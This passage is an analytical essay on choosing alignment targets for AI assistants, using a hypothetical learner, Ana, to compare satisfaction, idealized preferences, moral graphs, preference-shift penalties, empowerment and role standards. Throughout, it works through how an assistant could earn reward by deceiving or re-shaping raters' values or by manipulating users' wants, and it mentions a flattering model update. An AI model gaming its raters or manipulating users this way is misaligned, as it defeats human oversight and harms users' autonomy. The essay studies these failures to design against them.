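A rater's judgement depends on her beliefs about the facts and on how much weight she gives them. For example, the drug raises Alice's protection against stroke from 4 to 8 but lowers her energy from 8 to 5. If the developer's standard gives energy 60% of the weight, the drug scores 6.2 and going without it scores 6.4, so the assistant should advise against the drug.

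Suppose the assistant recommends the drug anyway. It could get a good rating by falsely claiming that Alice's energy will fall only to 6, which would raise the drug's score to 6.8. Or it could describe every fact correctly and persuade the rater that stroke protection and energy matter equally, which would make the scores 6.5 and 6. The second method changes what the rater values rather than deceiving her about the facts, so no blood test would expose it.

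A rater who gives the two equal weight has misapplied the standard, and if the 60% is written down, anyone can check her arithmetic. But rubrics rarely give weights for every choice an answer involves. With a criterion such as "recommends appropriate treatment", the rater has to supply her own. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the criteria in the part of HealthBench they studied. About 70% were classified as requiring a value judgement rather than a check of facts or procedure, though the figure is rough because the models agreed only moderately.

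So far the evidence concerns deception about facts. Wen and colleagues' questions had correct answers, Liang and colleagues told shoppers what to look for, and Lang and colleagues assume that the rater's values never change. None of this shows that training has led a model to change a rater's values. A developer could test for this by giving raters the full facts after they had judged. If they corrected their judgements, the model had misled them about the facts. If they stood by judgements that conflicted with the written standard and that a new group of raters didn't share, the model might have changed their values.

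### How much of the advantage survives

When human raters score an AI against an objective target, the AI can raise its score by changing the raters' attitudes, so the target no longer guarantees that changing attitudes is unrewarded. But people can still show that a rater's judgement was mistaken. If a rater approves a hundredfold overdose, a pharmacist can prove her wrong and the developer can correct the score. The developer has no such error to correct if the target is Ana's satisfaction and she is sincerely satisfied, because the target has then been met.

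The value of this depends on how often someone checks. Suppose ordinary raters give a misleading answer 8 and an honest one 7, while an expert with full access to the facts gives them 0 and 7. (These numbers are invented too.) If experts check a random share $q$ of the answers, the misleading answer averages $8(1-q)$, so the honest answer scores higher on average once $q$ is above one in eight. If ordinary raters gave the misleading answer 14 instead, experts would have to check more than half of all answers. The experts must also catch the fault, and the system mustn't be able to tell which answers they will see. Lang and colleagues mention a similar mixture of cheap and expensive ratings as one way forward.

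For Alice's blood pressure, this kind of checking is easy, and nearly all of the advantage remains. For medical advice, checking is possible but takes much more effort, so the advantage depends on how much effort the developer is willing to make. The advantage is weakest for goods such as autonomy, where even an expert who knows all the facts has to decide how much is enough. A persuasive system could influence that decision, and the expert would have no measurement to correct it with.

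## Using the judgement a person would make under better conditions

An assistant that aims at Ana's satisfaction gains by talking her out of learning Portuguese, and one that needs good marks from raters gains by persuading them to rate it well. Many philosophers would instead appeal to the judgement Ana would make if she knew the facts, felt calm and had thought the matter through. Her attitudes under those conditions are her *idealized* attitudes. If the assistant falsely tells her that adults can't learn languages and she happily gives up, the lie doesn't improve its score by this standard, because a better-informed Ana would still want to learn.

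Write $I(\theta)$ for the attitudes that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would reach under the better conditions. An assistant that moves her from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ gains nothing from the change itself as long as

$$I(\theta') = I(\theta).$$

Lies usually meet this condition, because full information corrects the false belief. As Dorsey pointed out, a pill like Faith's might not. A designer could handle such cases by using $I(\theta_0)$, which depends only on what the person was like before the assistant began. This is a version of privileged reward, so the assistant might still change her to bring about what those attitudes favour. The designer also has to decide what the better conditions are and find out what the person would want in them.

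### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Brandt's version, from 1979, is a process he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they could affect what she wants. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. The man in Harsanyi's example, who dislikes a stranger for having the same accent as his old teacher, might lose the dislike if he kept reminding himself that an accent is no evidence of character.

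When testing whether a desire is rational, Brandt allowed only facts and logic to change it. He excluded a therapist's prestige, rewards, punishments and value-laden language, and so ruled out many of the tools a manipulative assistant would use. But he accepted that a desire too deeply rooted to fade counts as rational, whatever its origin. An assistant that had years to cultivate a desire might therefore produce one that counts as rational.

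Full information can also change what is useful to a person. If Ana knew everything, she would already know Portuguese and wouldn't want lessons. Railton (1986) avoids this problem by asking what the fully informed person would want her *actual* self to want. In his example, Lonnie feels ill while travelling and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Similarly, an Ana who already spoke Portuguese could still advise the actual Ana to take lessons.

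### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended this idea from one person to humanity. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI should work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. The AI would act on these wishes where they agree. For example, nearly everyone might want humanity to survive, but people might never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI would leave those alone.

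Yudkowsky would extrapolate our wishes as if we were the people we wish we were, which goes further than correcting mistakes of fact. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating anyone. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes, because Fred would be horrified by it if his hatred faded as he hopes.

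Yudkowsky names three ways such an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability about what the person would come to want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

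He prefers this to a list of moral principles because people have hundreds of psychological drives. An AI that knew ten of them would ignore the rest, just as the welfare index left out friends. He also doubts that programmers deserve more say than anyone else. Coherent extrapolated volition is therefore only a starting procedure, which could replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favoured something else. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, advises against attempting it with the first advanced AI.

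### Comparing values one step at a time

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions use *thick models of value*, which record what people care about, why, and how their values fit together. Like other recent proposals, it doesn't try to predict what a finished, ideal version of a person would want. A plain ranking of options can't distinguish a considered value from an addiction or a passing fashion. Plain text isn't much better, since a slogan such as "family values" can stand for many different concerns. When a user says she wants to live healthily, an assistant with a thick model might find out that she cares about energy and joy in exercise rather than living as long as possible.

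The most developed example is the *moral graph*, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) present in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They recruited 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework. The process then had three stages.

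1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about how an AI should respond. If she gave a rule or a slogan, it asked what good the rule protects, or what she had paid attention to when she faced a similar choice. It turned her answers into a *values card*, which lists things to attend to when choosing, such as "opportunities for the child to find his own reasons". The card leaves out anything she cares about only as a means.

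2. GPT-4 wrote stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's. Other participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a value wiser than another, in a given context, if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns.

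3. Where most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, in which each value passes its score along its arrows.

PageRank can pick a different winner than a vote count would. Suppose 20 people judge that understanding why the boy refuses is wiser than setting firm rules, and five judge that helping him find his own reasons is wiser than understanding why he refuses. "Understand why" wins on votes, 20 to 5. With PageRank's usual settings, "firm rules" scores 18%, "understand why" 34% and "his own reasons" 47%, because PageRank passes the support that "understand why" receives from the first group on to "his own reasons".

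In the trial, 97% of participants arrived at a values card, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position. On abortion, the researchers looked at the value most common among participants who had had or considered one. As they added more participants' judgements, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a count of votes. This is an encouraging sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, though it concerns a single value on one topic.

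The trial shows that people can make such comparisons and are content with the outcome, but not that the winning values are wiser. The researchers also hadn't yet trained a model on those values. The graph concerns how a chatbot should treat people in general, so it doesn't determine whether Ana would be better off speaking Portuguese.

### What the better conditions leave unspecified

These methods require someone to describe the better conditions, though not to write a list of goods. Edelman and colleagues point out that the idea of preference doesn't determine what counts as "full information", so whoever defines that term draws on outside judgements about what matters. Arbital's account also concedes that terms such as "know more" are value-laden.

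The facts also have to reach the person in some form. The philosopher J. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that people can represent the same fact in different ways, with different effects on what they want. A patient might accept an operation after reading a description of it but refuse after watching a film of one. The description and the film are both accurate, so requiring her to know the facts vividly doesn't settle which to show her.

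A designer must decide which wants the idealization may change. *Constructive Alignment* observes that a person's preferences exist at several levels and over different periods, and that no level obviously has authority over the others. Ana might want to watch television tonight, pass an exam this summer and be closer to her grandmother for the rest of their lives. An idealization that removes impulses will favour the last of these, but one that removes family pressure might not.

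*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the problem of choosing a target from those of finding out what people want and coping with changes in what they want. Idealization gives an outline answer to what the target should be, but it makes finding out what people want harder, as Harsanyi conceded about true preferences. When many people are involved, someone also has to choose how to combine their wishes. The paper cites Baum and Slavkovik's argument that combining preferences can move the value judgements elsewhere without removing them.

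Some of the conditions are easier to check than others. According to *Position* (2026), accuracy is already part of what it means to know more, and people can test it against outside evidence. Honesty toward the user is different, because an AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition would deceive users if idealized people approved of some well-meant deception. *Position* would forbid such deception whatever idealized people wanted.

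### Whether one person could compare every life

Brandt and Railton assume that a fully informed person could compare all the lives open to her. Sobel argued in 1994 that she might not be able to, because she would have to experience a life to know what it is like. If she lived the lives one after another, her memories of earlier lives would distort her experience of later ones. For example, she couldn't learn what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community without knowing of any alternative, because she would already know of many. If she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, it is unclear how she would react to them or why her reaction should be authoritative.

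Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the adviser's own character is a further obstacle. A timid person can't appreciate an adventurous life as fully as an adventurous person does, and vice versa. No one can have all the traits needed to appreciate every life from the inside. An adviser with only some of them will favour the lives that suit those traits.

Sobel suggested that an adviser with vast experience could come to see her actual self's life as so limited that she would recommend death. In a comment on Arbital's page, a reader proposes giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time and resources. This would make the adviser more like the person she advises, but the designer would then have to set a limit on the time and resources.

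These objections are most serious for choices that would change what a person is like, such as Bykvist's choice between marriage and single life. They hardly affect Fred's boxes or Lonnie's milk, where one missing fact explains the mistake. A moral graph partly avoids them, because nobody has to compare all values at once. But a long chain of small improvements may lead to a value that people at the start would reject. Klingefjord and colleagues assume that judgements carry over along such chains, and think their data support this for at least one step.

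Eden Lin argued in 2019 that subjectivists about well-being don't need to idealize a person's attitudes. Like Bykvist, Lin would judge each possible life by the attitudes the person would have in that life. If Sobel's woman would be miserable married to her high-school sweetheart, her attitudes in that life already count against it, so we don't need to ask what a fully informed version of her would want.

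If Lin is right, idealization isn't needed to explain ordinary mistakes about the future. But an assistant that used Lin's standard as its target could still gain by talking Ana out of Portuguese. A designer may therefore want to use idealized attitudes to protect against influence, even if the best theory of well-being doesn't require them.

### When the system guides the reflection

This protection depends on who works out what Ana would want. If the assistant helps her reflect, it can influence her without telling a single lie. Suppose her inclination to learn Portuguese runs from 0 to 10 and starts at 5. Thinking about her grandmother moves her halfway to 10, and thinking about her lost evenings moves her halfway to 0. (This is an invented model in which recent thoughts count for more.)

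| Order | Start | After one thought | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother, then evenings | 5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Evenings, then grandmother | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

Ana considers the same two facts in each row, but she ends up more inclined to learn than not only in the second. More reflection doesn't solve the problem, because if she keeps alternating between the two thoughts, her inclination ends up swinging between 3⅓ and 6⅔, and whoever decides when she stops also decides the outcome. If she gave everything equal weight regardless of order, nobody could steer her this way. Brandt's rules would stop an assistant from flattering or rewarding her, but they don't specify the order in which she considers the facts.

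The stories behind the moral graph carry a similar risk of manipulation. GPT-4 wrote them to make each move from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. In the homework example, the winning value depended on five people's response to a story. The researchers found that people who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as everyone else. The interviewer could have uncovered what these people cared about, but a skilful interviewer might get the same result by talking them into new values. The researchers claim robustness only for well-meaning participants, not for people trying to rig the outcome.

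If the assistant instead predicts what Ana would conclude on reflection, without involving her, it can't sway her during the process, but its prediction becomes the target. If it is also rewarded for satisfying that prediction, it gains by predicting that she would want something easy. A developer could remove that incentive by having a separate system make the prediction, but that system could still be wrong in ways that the assistant learns to exploit.

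Yudkowsky's idea of distance helps explain why this is so hard to fix. Ana can check an extrapolation that stays close to her, because she would readily agree with it once someone explained it. But if the assistant has already changed her, the change may affect both the extrapolation and her agreement. A longer extrapolation could undo more of the assistant's influence, but she may not understand the result well enough to notice an error. Yudkowsky thinks that when one person helps another, the helper shouldn't go beyond what the other would readily agree to. He doesn't apply this limit to a powerful AI, because he thinks it would be wrong to give Fred a genie that explained why his wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway.

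Edelman and colleagues hope that models of how people learn about values will distinguish changes a person would endorse on reflection from changes produced by pressure or manipulation. But they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and they list the difference between moral assistance and subtle manipulation among their open questions. Until someone can tell the two apart, a person's endorsement after guided reflection is weak evidence that the guidance was fair.

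### Whether errors in a procedure are easier to find

Defenders of idealization can accept that it needs a specification and still prefer to specify a procedure rather than a list. People can test a procedure on cases where they know the answer, and if it gives Fred the empty box, they know something is wrong with it. If a list leaves out friendship, people may not notice until somebody loses her friends. People who disagree about the answer can also agree on a method for finding it. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree that experiments should settle it.

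Testing helps with mistakes of fact. It helps less with changes in basic wants, where there may be no agreed answer to test against. Arbital also recognizes a limit to testing. If designers keep revising the procedure until its results look acceptable, they will probably end up with the first version whose remaining flaws are hidden. If they reject every result that shocks them, they bring back their own views. For example, ancient Greeks who had built such a system might have switched it off when they saw a future without glorious deaths in battle.

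Designers could also run several procedures and trust an answer only when all the procedures agree on it. Suppose each of three procedures gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong only about 1.5% of the time. But if half of each procedure's mistakes come from a flaw that all three share, a unanimous answer is wrong about 14% of the time. Using the same language model to write the arguments for all three could easily introduce such a flaw.

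Different procedures may also give permanently different answers. Yudkowsky allowed that reasonable starting definitions might each lead to a different stable result, or all lead to much the same one. Laukkonen and colleagues don't assume that human flourishing has a single coherent end point. If it has no such end point, the designer's choice of procedure partly determines what counts as good for Ana, and she could reasonably ask why she didn't get to make that choice.

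### Testing whether reflection converges

Researchers could begin to find out how much the starting point matters. They might give one group of people mainly reasons to learn a language and another mainly reasons not to, so that the groups' attitudes moved apart. Both groups would then reflect on the same complete set of facts, in an order chosen at random for each person. The share of the original influence that reflection removed would be

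$$1 - \frac{\text{gap between the groups after reflection}}{\text{gap before reflection}}.$$

If the groups were 2 points apart before reflecting and half a point apart afterwards, reflection would have removed 75% of the influence. The researchers would check again some weeks later, in case people had only given similar answers on the day. They would also compare people who reflected alone with people guided by different AI models, to see whether the choice of guide affected the result.

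Moral graphs need a further test, in which half the participants read a story about a character who moves from one value to another, and half read an equally persuasive story in which the character moves the opposite way. If most people in both groups say the character became wiser, they are responding to the storytelling, and the graph's arrow from one value to the other is little evidence that the second is wiser.

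Convergence wouldn't prove the shared answer was good for people, since they might all have the same bias. But it would mean an assistant had less to gain from choosing the order or the starting point. If different orders led to lasting differences, a designer who wanted to use idealized attitudes would have to choose an order and justify it to the people it affected. An experiment lasting a few weeks could test for convergence in a decision like Ana's, but not in the much longer extrapolations Yudkowsky had in mind.

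## Requiring benefit and agreement together, or limiting influence

Ana's assistant can raise her satisfaction by talking her out of learning Portuguese, or raise her test score by drilling her on the examiner's words, but neither trick raises both. A designer could therefore require both to rise, without working out what Ana would want under better conditions.

### Good for her and wanted by her

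Parfit (1984) suggested in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* that a person's good might consist of having things such as knowledge, mutual love and an awareness of beauty, while strongly wanting them. Philosophers now call this a *hybrid theory* of well-being. Heathwood lists several philosophers who have developed it, including Shelly Kagan, who in 2009 explored the idea that being well off means enjoying what is good.

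Parfit considered the hedonist argument that knowledge would be worth nothing to someone who didn't enjoy it and had no wish to keep it, so all the value must lie in the enjoyment. He replied that this follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge and the desire for it might each be worth little alone but a great deal together.

Getting what one wants also seems insufficient for a good life. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and Parfit adds that the man knows he could do important work in mathematics instead. Many people find it hard to believe that counting grass is the best life for him. If the hybrid theory is right, each side in the debate "saw only half of the truth".

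Parfit didn't commit himself to the hybrid theory, and Heathwood isn't sure that it fully answers Railton's worry about alienation. One reason for doubt is that, according to the theory, the grass counter doesn't benefit from a life he finds completely absorbing, because counting grass isn't on the list of goods.

A designer can use the idea without deciding whether it is true. A simple version scores each option by the lower of its two numbers. The table adds a fourth option to Ana's original three.

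| What the assistant does | Ana's satisfaction | Vocabulary test | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches her well | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Persuades her that languages are not worth learning | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Drills only the words on the test | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Drills those words and persuades her that passing the test was all she wanted | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Teaching beats the other two original options, but the fourth option beats teaching. The fourth option scores higher than teaching in both columns, so it would also win under any other way of combining the scores, such as adding or multiplying them.

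The joint requirement still makes manipulation harder, because the fourth option works only if the test is poor and Ana's wants are easy to change. If the designer adds a conversation to the test, Ana might score 3 after drilling and 7 after good teaching, so teaching wins however pleased she is with the drilling. If the designer instead keeps the poor test but scores satisfaction by what Ana wanted at the start, drilling earns 4 and teaching wins again.

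Fixing either measure is enough here. But if the assistant can always talk Ana into a satisfaction score of 9, only the test separates good options from bad ones. The joint requirement then works like an objective target, and anything the designer left out of the test matters as much as it would if the test were used alone.

The designer must also decide how points of satisfaction compare with marks on the test. If a stricter examiner halves every mark, teaching scores 3.5 and ordinary drilling scores 4, so drilling now beats teaching even though the lessons haven't changed.

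Another difficulty is that the assistant scores higher if it makes Ana want things that are good for her. Good teachers do this for their students too, but the assistant would score just as well if it made her keen to study by playing on her fear of disappointing her grandmother.

One possible remedy is to count manipulation as bad for a person whatever she wants. Parfit includes being manipulated and being deceived among his examples of things that might be bad in this way. If manipulation subtracted 5 points, the fourth option would fall from 9 to 4, but the designer would then have to define and detect manipulation. Also, if good things benefit Ana only when she wants them, as the hybrid theory holds, then perhaps manipulation harms her only when she minds it, and the assistant could get her not to mind.

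### Penalizing changes in what people want

A designer could also lower a system's score when the system changes people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this in a simulation of a recommender, a system that chooses what appears in a user's feed.

1. Train a model on records of what an existing recommender showed people and what they picked. The model learns to estimate their preferences from their choices, and to predict how those preferences will change.
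2. Use the model to simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under a new recommender, before anyone deploys it.
3. Compare the result with changes that the designer trusts, which the paper calls *safe shifts*.

Write $x_t$ for the item a user picks at step $t$, $u_t$ for her preferences under the new recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ for her preferences if they had changed only in trusted ways. Items and preferences are both lists of numbers, and $x_t^{\top}u_t$ is how much she values the item. The distance between the two developments is

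$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top}u_t - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

In words, it is the extra value that she places on what she picks because the recommender has changed her.

Suppose a user values a news story at 6 and an outrage video at 2, and the recommender shows her outrage videos until she values each at 9. By her original preferences, each is worth 2, so the penalty is 9 − 2 = 7. If the designer subtracts the whole penalty, an outrage video scores 2 and the news story scores 6. If the designer subtracts less than three-sevenths of it, the outrage video still scores higher.

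Carroll and colleagues proposed two kinds of safe shift. In the cruder one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, *natural preference shifts*, preferences develop as they would if the recommender picked items at random, which is a rough substitute for having no recommender.

In the simulation, a far-sighted recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one, which planned only one step ahead, did the same to a lesser degree. On the paper's measure, the far-sighted recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. Users still engaged with what the penalized recommender showed them.

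This shows that a penalty can work on users whose behaviour the researchers programmed. The learned model predicted changes in preferences almost as well as the simulation's true rules did. Real people may be less predictable. The method also assumes that the designer knows how preferences lead to choices, and it has to predict how people will react to a recommender that nobody has used yet.

The designer must still decide which changes are safe. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so the penalty will also discourage some harmless ones. A random feed isn't neutral either, because its contents depend on what the platform stocks. An assistant like Ana's has no obvious equivalent of a random feed, because we would learn nothing about how her wants would naturally develop if it produced random sentences.

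The penalty also applies only to what people end up choosing. Suppose the assistant destroys Ana's interest in Portuguese and then offers her free evenings. The penalty is zero because she values free evenings exactly as much as before. The penalty removes the reward for inflating her taste for free evenings but does nothing to preserve her wish to learn.

The existing recommender has also had years to shape the preferences the new one starts from. In 2024, Carroll and a different group of co-authors showed that scoring a system by people's initial or natural preferences can still reward it for changing people as a means to an end, as with Derek, the reluctant poet.

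### Constraints on how a person may change

*Constructive Alignment* uses constraints instead of a single penalty. It calls them *meta-preferences*, since they concern how a system may change a person's preferences.

People have preferences about how they change. Ana might be glad if a teacher made her fonder of Portuguese novels, but not if an app made her fonder of the app. In their paper, however, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran chose five constraints themselves rather than learning them from individual users, and they present the five as one possible set.

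A designer who wanted to use Ana's own preferences about change would have to ask her about them, and the question could affect her answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read how many patients survive, rather than how many die, although the odds were the same.

The designer also can't ignore every desire that a person would rather not have. Parfit considered this as a reply to his case of the addictive drug, since you would rather not crave a dose each morning. But someone in great pain would also rather not have her intense desire for the pain to stop, because if she didn't mind the sensation, it wouldn't be painful. Ignoring that desire would imply that the pain isn't bad for her.

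The constraint called *inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. If $D_t$ measures the conflict at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflict less weight, the constraint is

$$\sum_t \gamma^t D_t \le \varepsilon.$$

The formula is meant for cases like that of a man who works longer hours to support his family and then has no time for them. *Constructive Alignment* suggests changing the practical goal so that it serves the deeper commitment again, but the formula gives the same result if he stops caring about his family instead.

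Suppose Ana would spend 26 weeks torn between her Portuguese lessons and television, and each such week adds 1 to the total. If the limit is 10, teaching her breaks the constraint, but the assistant may persuade her within three weeks to forget about Portuguese, because the total is then only 3.

The constraint against making a person's beliefs less accurate stops the assistant from telling Ana that adults can't learn languages, but it still allows the assistant to remind her every day of the evenings she is giving up, as long as her beliefs stay accurate.

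The limit on total influence is more likely to stop this, but that depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a human tutor, and most tutors teach to the test, persuading Ana to care only about the test may use very little of the allowance, because those tutors would have moved her wants in the same direction.

*Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that it does not settle how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, regret, influence and error, where to set the limits, or which baseline to use. Besides a list of goods, a designer who adopts it needs a detailed view of which changes in a person are acceptable. The paper proposes reserving this effort for systems that have a large influence on people or stay with them for a long time, and using simpler models for the rest.

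### Keeping other choices open

An assistant could serve the wants Ana expresses without reducing her ability to choose something else. Researchers call a person's control over what happens next her *empowerment*, and often measure it by how strongly her actions $A$ determine the later state of the world $S'$:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S').$$

Here $I$ is *mutual information*, how much you learn about the outcome from knowing her action, and the maximum is taken over the ways she might choose her actions. If Ana can choose between two evening classes and always gets the one she picks, her empowerment is one bit. With four classes it is two bits. If there are two classes but a faulty booking system puts her in the wrong one a quarter of the time, it falls to about 0.19 bits.

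In 2020, Yuqing Du and co-authors proposed training assistants to increase a person's control over her surroundings, so that the assistants wouldn't need to work out her goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites this work when it describes a good assistant as one that helps people make informed choices without deciding for them which option is best.

An assistant that aims only at empowerment doesn't gain by making Ana easier to please. But it may also lose nothing by talking her out of studying Portuguese. She would have as much control over her evenings as before, because the classes would still be there and she could still afford them, but she would no longer be interested in taking them.

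*Constructive Alignment* recognizes this problem and holds that a system must also preserve a person's ability to revise her beliefs and wants. That ability is harder to define. If an option counts only while a person might take it, a cult that convinces a woman never to leave reduces her options, but so does a doctor who convinces her never to smoke again. The designer needs another way to tell these cases apart.

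The basic measure also ignores how much the outcomes matter. A free choice among 64 television programmes counts as six bits, while a free choice among four careers counts as two. To correct this, the designer must either decide which outcomes matter, which requires something like a list of goods, or ask Ana, which makes her attitudes part of the target again.

A rule against ever reducing a user's options would be too strict, because nearly everything she does closes some of them off. If she spends an evening in class, for example, she can't spend it at home. Maximizing her options would also be a mistake, because it would give the assistant a reason to discourage her from making promises or settling on a career. London and Heidari's model avoids both problems by protecting particular options: a life that reaches every minimum, and the lives that are best by her own plan. This works only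 because someone has specified the minimums.

*Constructive Alignment* would give options more weight when the system is less certain about what a person wants. Suppose an assistant has confidence $c$ about what Ana wants, and scores each plan by giving weight $c$ to her satisfaction and $1-c$ to her options. (The formula and numbers are invented.) Keeping Ana enrolled in her course scores 6 for satisfaction and 8 for options. Cancelling her place for good scores 9 and 2. At $c = 0.5$, keeping her enrolled wins by 7 to 5.5, but once $c$ is above two-thirds, cancelling wins. So if the assistant can make Ana certain that she wants her evenings free, it no longer has to protect her option to take the course.

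### Standards for a role

A human tutor works to standards that no single pupil sets. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI systems should likewise meet standards suited to their roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate them. It sketches the standard for a general assistant as follows:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another.
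- When a choice is hard, it doesn't pretend to know which option is better.
- It can put her values ahead of her immediate requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

These standards mostly concern how the assistant behaves, not how satisfied Ana is at the end. The assistant breaks them if it plays on her fears to make her give up Portuguese, even if she is glad afterwards, but not if she gives up because it gave her honest reasons. The standards therefore suit a designer who thinks that Ana is equally well off in both cases but that the assistant wrongs her in the first. If someone can show that the persuasion was manipulative, they also cover the fourth option, in which the assistant changes Ana's values by persuading her that the test was all she wanted.

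That proviso is the main specification problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* acknowledges that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones, and it offers its account of a good assistant as suggestions, not a final answer. It argues that a single score is adequate only for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one thing off against another.

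The proposal is close to existing practice. When people compare chatbot answers for training, they usually judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would enjoy more as users. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore treats their choices as evidence about a standard. But training still rewards the model based on the raters' judgments, so a model can earn reward by convincing them it is a good assistant even if it isn't.

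The outcome of a negotiation also depends on the parties' attitudes. In the invented version of Sen's household, the wife counted part of her husband's food as a gain to herself and ended up with a third less to eat, and both spouses could sincerely agree to that division. Similarly, people who have used agreeable chatbots for years may come to expect agreement from an assistant and negotiate for standards that require it.

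If people can't agree, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests using the norms they would agree on if they bargained. Someone then has to predict the outcome of that bargain, which is much like predicting what Ana would want on reflection. If a system has little effect on outsiders, each group could instead run its own system by its own standards. That settles disputes between groups but does not protect Ana from an assistant that she alone uses and has learned to trust.

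### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), it said that its models should behave like a "high-integrity human assistant", helping users make their own best decisions and not steering them with an agenda. This combines a standard based on a role with a concern for the user's ability to choose.

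That version also gives OpenAI the most authority, followed by the developers who build products on its models, then users. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines, within limits that OpenAI sets. This lets people adapt a model to their needs, but OpenAI has to decide which protections nobody can switch off. If Ana could switch off honest criticism, an assistant rewarded for her approval would gain by persuading her to do so.

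Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

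By this standard, an assistant that translated everything for Ana would fail her, because she asked to learn. But the standard depends on her idealized attitudes, and the assistant may be able to shape those. If it spent months convincing her that nobody needs a second language when software can translate, she might endorse relying on it even after calm reflection, with all her facts right.

"Best decisions" and "long-term flourishing" are not quantities that a model can simply maximize, so an optimizer has no fixed formula to exploit. But during training, raters still have to judge whether particular answers meet these standards, and the model can again sway those raters.

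Publishing a principle also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI published the February 2025 version about ten weeks before releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users.
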